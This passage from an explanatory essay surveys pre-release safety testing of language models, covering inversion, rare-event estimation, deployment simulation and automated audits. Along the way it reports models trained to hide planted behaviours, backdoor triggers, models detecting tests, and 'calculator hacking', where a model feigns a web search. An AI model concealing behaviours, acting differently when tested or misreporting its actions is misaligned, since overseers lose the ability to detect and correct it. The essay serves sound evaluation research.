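The essay proposes that an enhanced version of the model oversee the model. Because a misaligned model could make a bad overseer, the essay suggests using an earlier version that the developer already trusts. Self-inversion has a similar weakness, because the model under test also selects the prompts used to test it.

Even a cooperative model may fail to identify the inputs that lead to its own mistakes. Suppose it confuses two drugs with similar names and recommends the wrong dose. If the developer asks which questions would cause this error, the model will rely on the same confused knowledge and may leave those questions out. Safety training can also interfere, since a model that refuses harmful requests may refuse to write them too.

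An uncooperative model could conceal a trigger. Nobody knows how often this would happen in practice, but researchers have trained models to hide behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 against such models. The agent's success varied greatly with how the hidden behaviour had been planted, and it did worse when the training had also discouraged disclosure. Its success rate on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its chance of finding another kind.

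A separate inverse model isn't trained to protect the target and need not share its gaps. Zhao and colleagues show a related benefit of separate models in a small experiment on outputs. They trained the very small model DistilGPT2 to avoid offensive completions of "This man is a". With ordinary reinforcement learning, the probability of offensive completions fell quickly and then levelled off, because the model rarely produced them anymore and so had few to learn from. When a second model kept finding offensive completions that the first might still produce, the probability kept falling to a much lower level.

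A separate inverse model can learn about the target only from the target's behavior. If a trigger and its effect never appear in the data, the separate model has no basis for connecting them, even though the target's weights must contain the connection. The target may be unable to report what its weights contain, or may refuse to, and the separate model doesn't withhold what it has learned. A developer can therefore collect proposals from both and run them all through the target.

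The forward check can fail if the target detects that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. A bad answer during a test is still evidence of a problem, but a good answer is less reassuring if the model could easily detect the test. A prompt that looks like something a user would send is therefore more useful than a strange one aimed at the same behaviour.

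### Rates for random inputs

Some researchers estimate how often a model will behave in a certain way, instead of searching for a prompt that makes it do so. *Low probability estimation* does this for inputs drawn from a specified distribution, when the behaviour is too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton studied it with three tiny models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of certain kinds, such as Python code tokens, and the behaviour was choosing a particular next token.

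The chosen tokens came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Their true rates came from running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. Each estimation method was then allowed only 65,536 model runs.

One group of methods uses gradients, much as GCG does, to search for inputs that produce the token, and weights each input found by P(x)/q(x). If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash appears. The hash function behaves as if it picked its outputs at random, so each one should come up about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries.

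Their main alternative, *quadratic logit decomposition*, estimates the rate without finding an input. It records the model's last hidden state for each random input and splits it into two parts, one pointing towards the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

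The search methods did better in Wu and Hilton's tests. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted every set of estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. They did this partly because their score is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. The search methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition usually gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They suggest that developers worried about a catastrophe may prefer a method that overestimates, since an underestimate could lead them to miss a real danger.

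Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied rate estimation to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for answers that ran on far too long, and needed access only to the models' text. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw random vectors, turn each into a string of tokens, and give the strings to the model.
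2. Keep the strings that lead to the longest answers, such as the top tenth.
3. Make small random changes to their vectors, and accept only changes that keep the answer at least as long as the cutoff.
4. Repeat with a higher cutoff until enough answers reach the length of interest.

If each round keeps a tenth of the strings, reaching that length after six rounds means a rate of about one in a million. The method needed as few as 200 runs. But its prompts come from random vectors, not users, and the rates changed a lot when Eshra and colleagues used a different model to turn vectors into tokens. They say the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a failure would occur in deployment.

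### Prompts that fail only occasionally

The bad prompts in the medical example always produced bad advice, but many real prompts do so only occasionally, which makes a single forward check unreliable. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 undisguised harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

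They then used importance sampling to estimate the rate for each request. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its hidden states, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues changed the model's weights instead and estimated rates as low as one in a billion. However, they tested only GPT-2 and a small Gemma model, mostly on simple events whose true rates they could work out.

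Both methods require a known prompt, so a developer could use them after an inversion method, which finds the prompt but usually leaves its failure rate uncertain. That rate may not apply to similar prompts, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude.

Both methods are recent. In February 2026, before either paper appeared, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, described such analysis as "still in its infancy".

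### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use a small sample of prompts to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment is likely to be. For each prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested. A prompt that never fails during the test can still have a measurable chance of failure, because the tester can compute how likely the model is to answer it with a specific harmful sentence.

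Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it continues to halve with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

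In the main experiment, another model wrote prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast based on a bell curve was too low 72% of the time, which could give a developer false confidence.

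They can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a deployment, which can be high even when every prompt is unlikely to fail. If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The method requires the test prompts to be a fair sample of the prompts in deployment and the trend to continue, which Jones and colleagues checked only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. A backdoor would break the trend. If none of the 1,000 test prompts contains the odd phrase about lighthouses, their elicitation probabilities won't show that the phrase triggers insults. An inverse model has some chance of finding such a phrase, while forecasting is better suited to failures that become gradually more likely as prompts get closer to some weak point.

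### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* estimates more directly what users would encounter. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. They don't need to estimate P(x), because the prompts are a sample of real traffic.

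The simulation was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The predicted rate of a behaviour was generally within a factor of two to five of its rate after release. When the rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for predictions based on OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its rate forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

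The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They suspect the main source of these differences was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that served real users. They say they have since addressed this. So even a perfect sample of prompts would not guarantee an accurate rate.

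Simulation is still likely to miss very rare failures. If something goes wrong in one conversation in ten million, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that choice. An inverse model could help choose them.

Suppose a company has 100 million logged prompts, of which 100 would make the new model give dangerous medical advice. An inverse model can score every prompt by how likely it is to have produced such advice. The company tests the 100,000 highest-scoring prompts, plus 100,000 chosen at random from the rest. If 60 of the bad prompts are in the top group, the company finds those 60. Each failure in the random group counts as about 1,000 failures, because the company tested about one in 1,000 of those prompts.

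This avoids the need to know P(x) or q(x), since the company decides how likely each logged prompt is to enter the test. It doesn't solve the problem of coverage, because the random group has only about a 4% chance of including any of the other 40 bad prompts. The company would usually estimate 60 failures instead of 100, but it would know that real users had sent those 60 prompts. No one seems to have tested this combination.

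### What developers run before a release

Anthropic uses investigator models before releases, but they aren't trained to invert the target model. Its main tool is an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, people write about 1,150 descriptions of situations, and an investigator model turns them into 2,300 test sessions for each target. The investigator can play the user, make up tool results, write the start of the target's replies, and return to an earlier point to try something else. A separate model scores the target on about 30 aspects of its behaviour.

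Anthropic publishes the results in *system cards*, its documents about new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the audit, along with reports from pilot users, monitoring and tests by outside organisations. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the audit. For the later Mythos 5.1, it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour.

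These audits search forwards, starting from a situation and observing what the target does. They can find behaviours nobody thought to describe, but they depend on people or models thinking of the right situations. An audit score is an average over situations that Anthropic chose, so it doesn't estimate how often users would see a failure.

There is some evidence on how much such a search would miss. Anthropic built a red-teaming agent to look for unspecified problems in its Claude 4 models before release. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but people had to read many transcripts to pick out the real problems. Because the sample was only ten behaviours, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

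There seems to be no well-documented case of a company deciding whether to release a model by using inversion in the narrow sense, working back from a chosen bad output to a prompt. Companies don't publish every test they run, so some may be using it privately.
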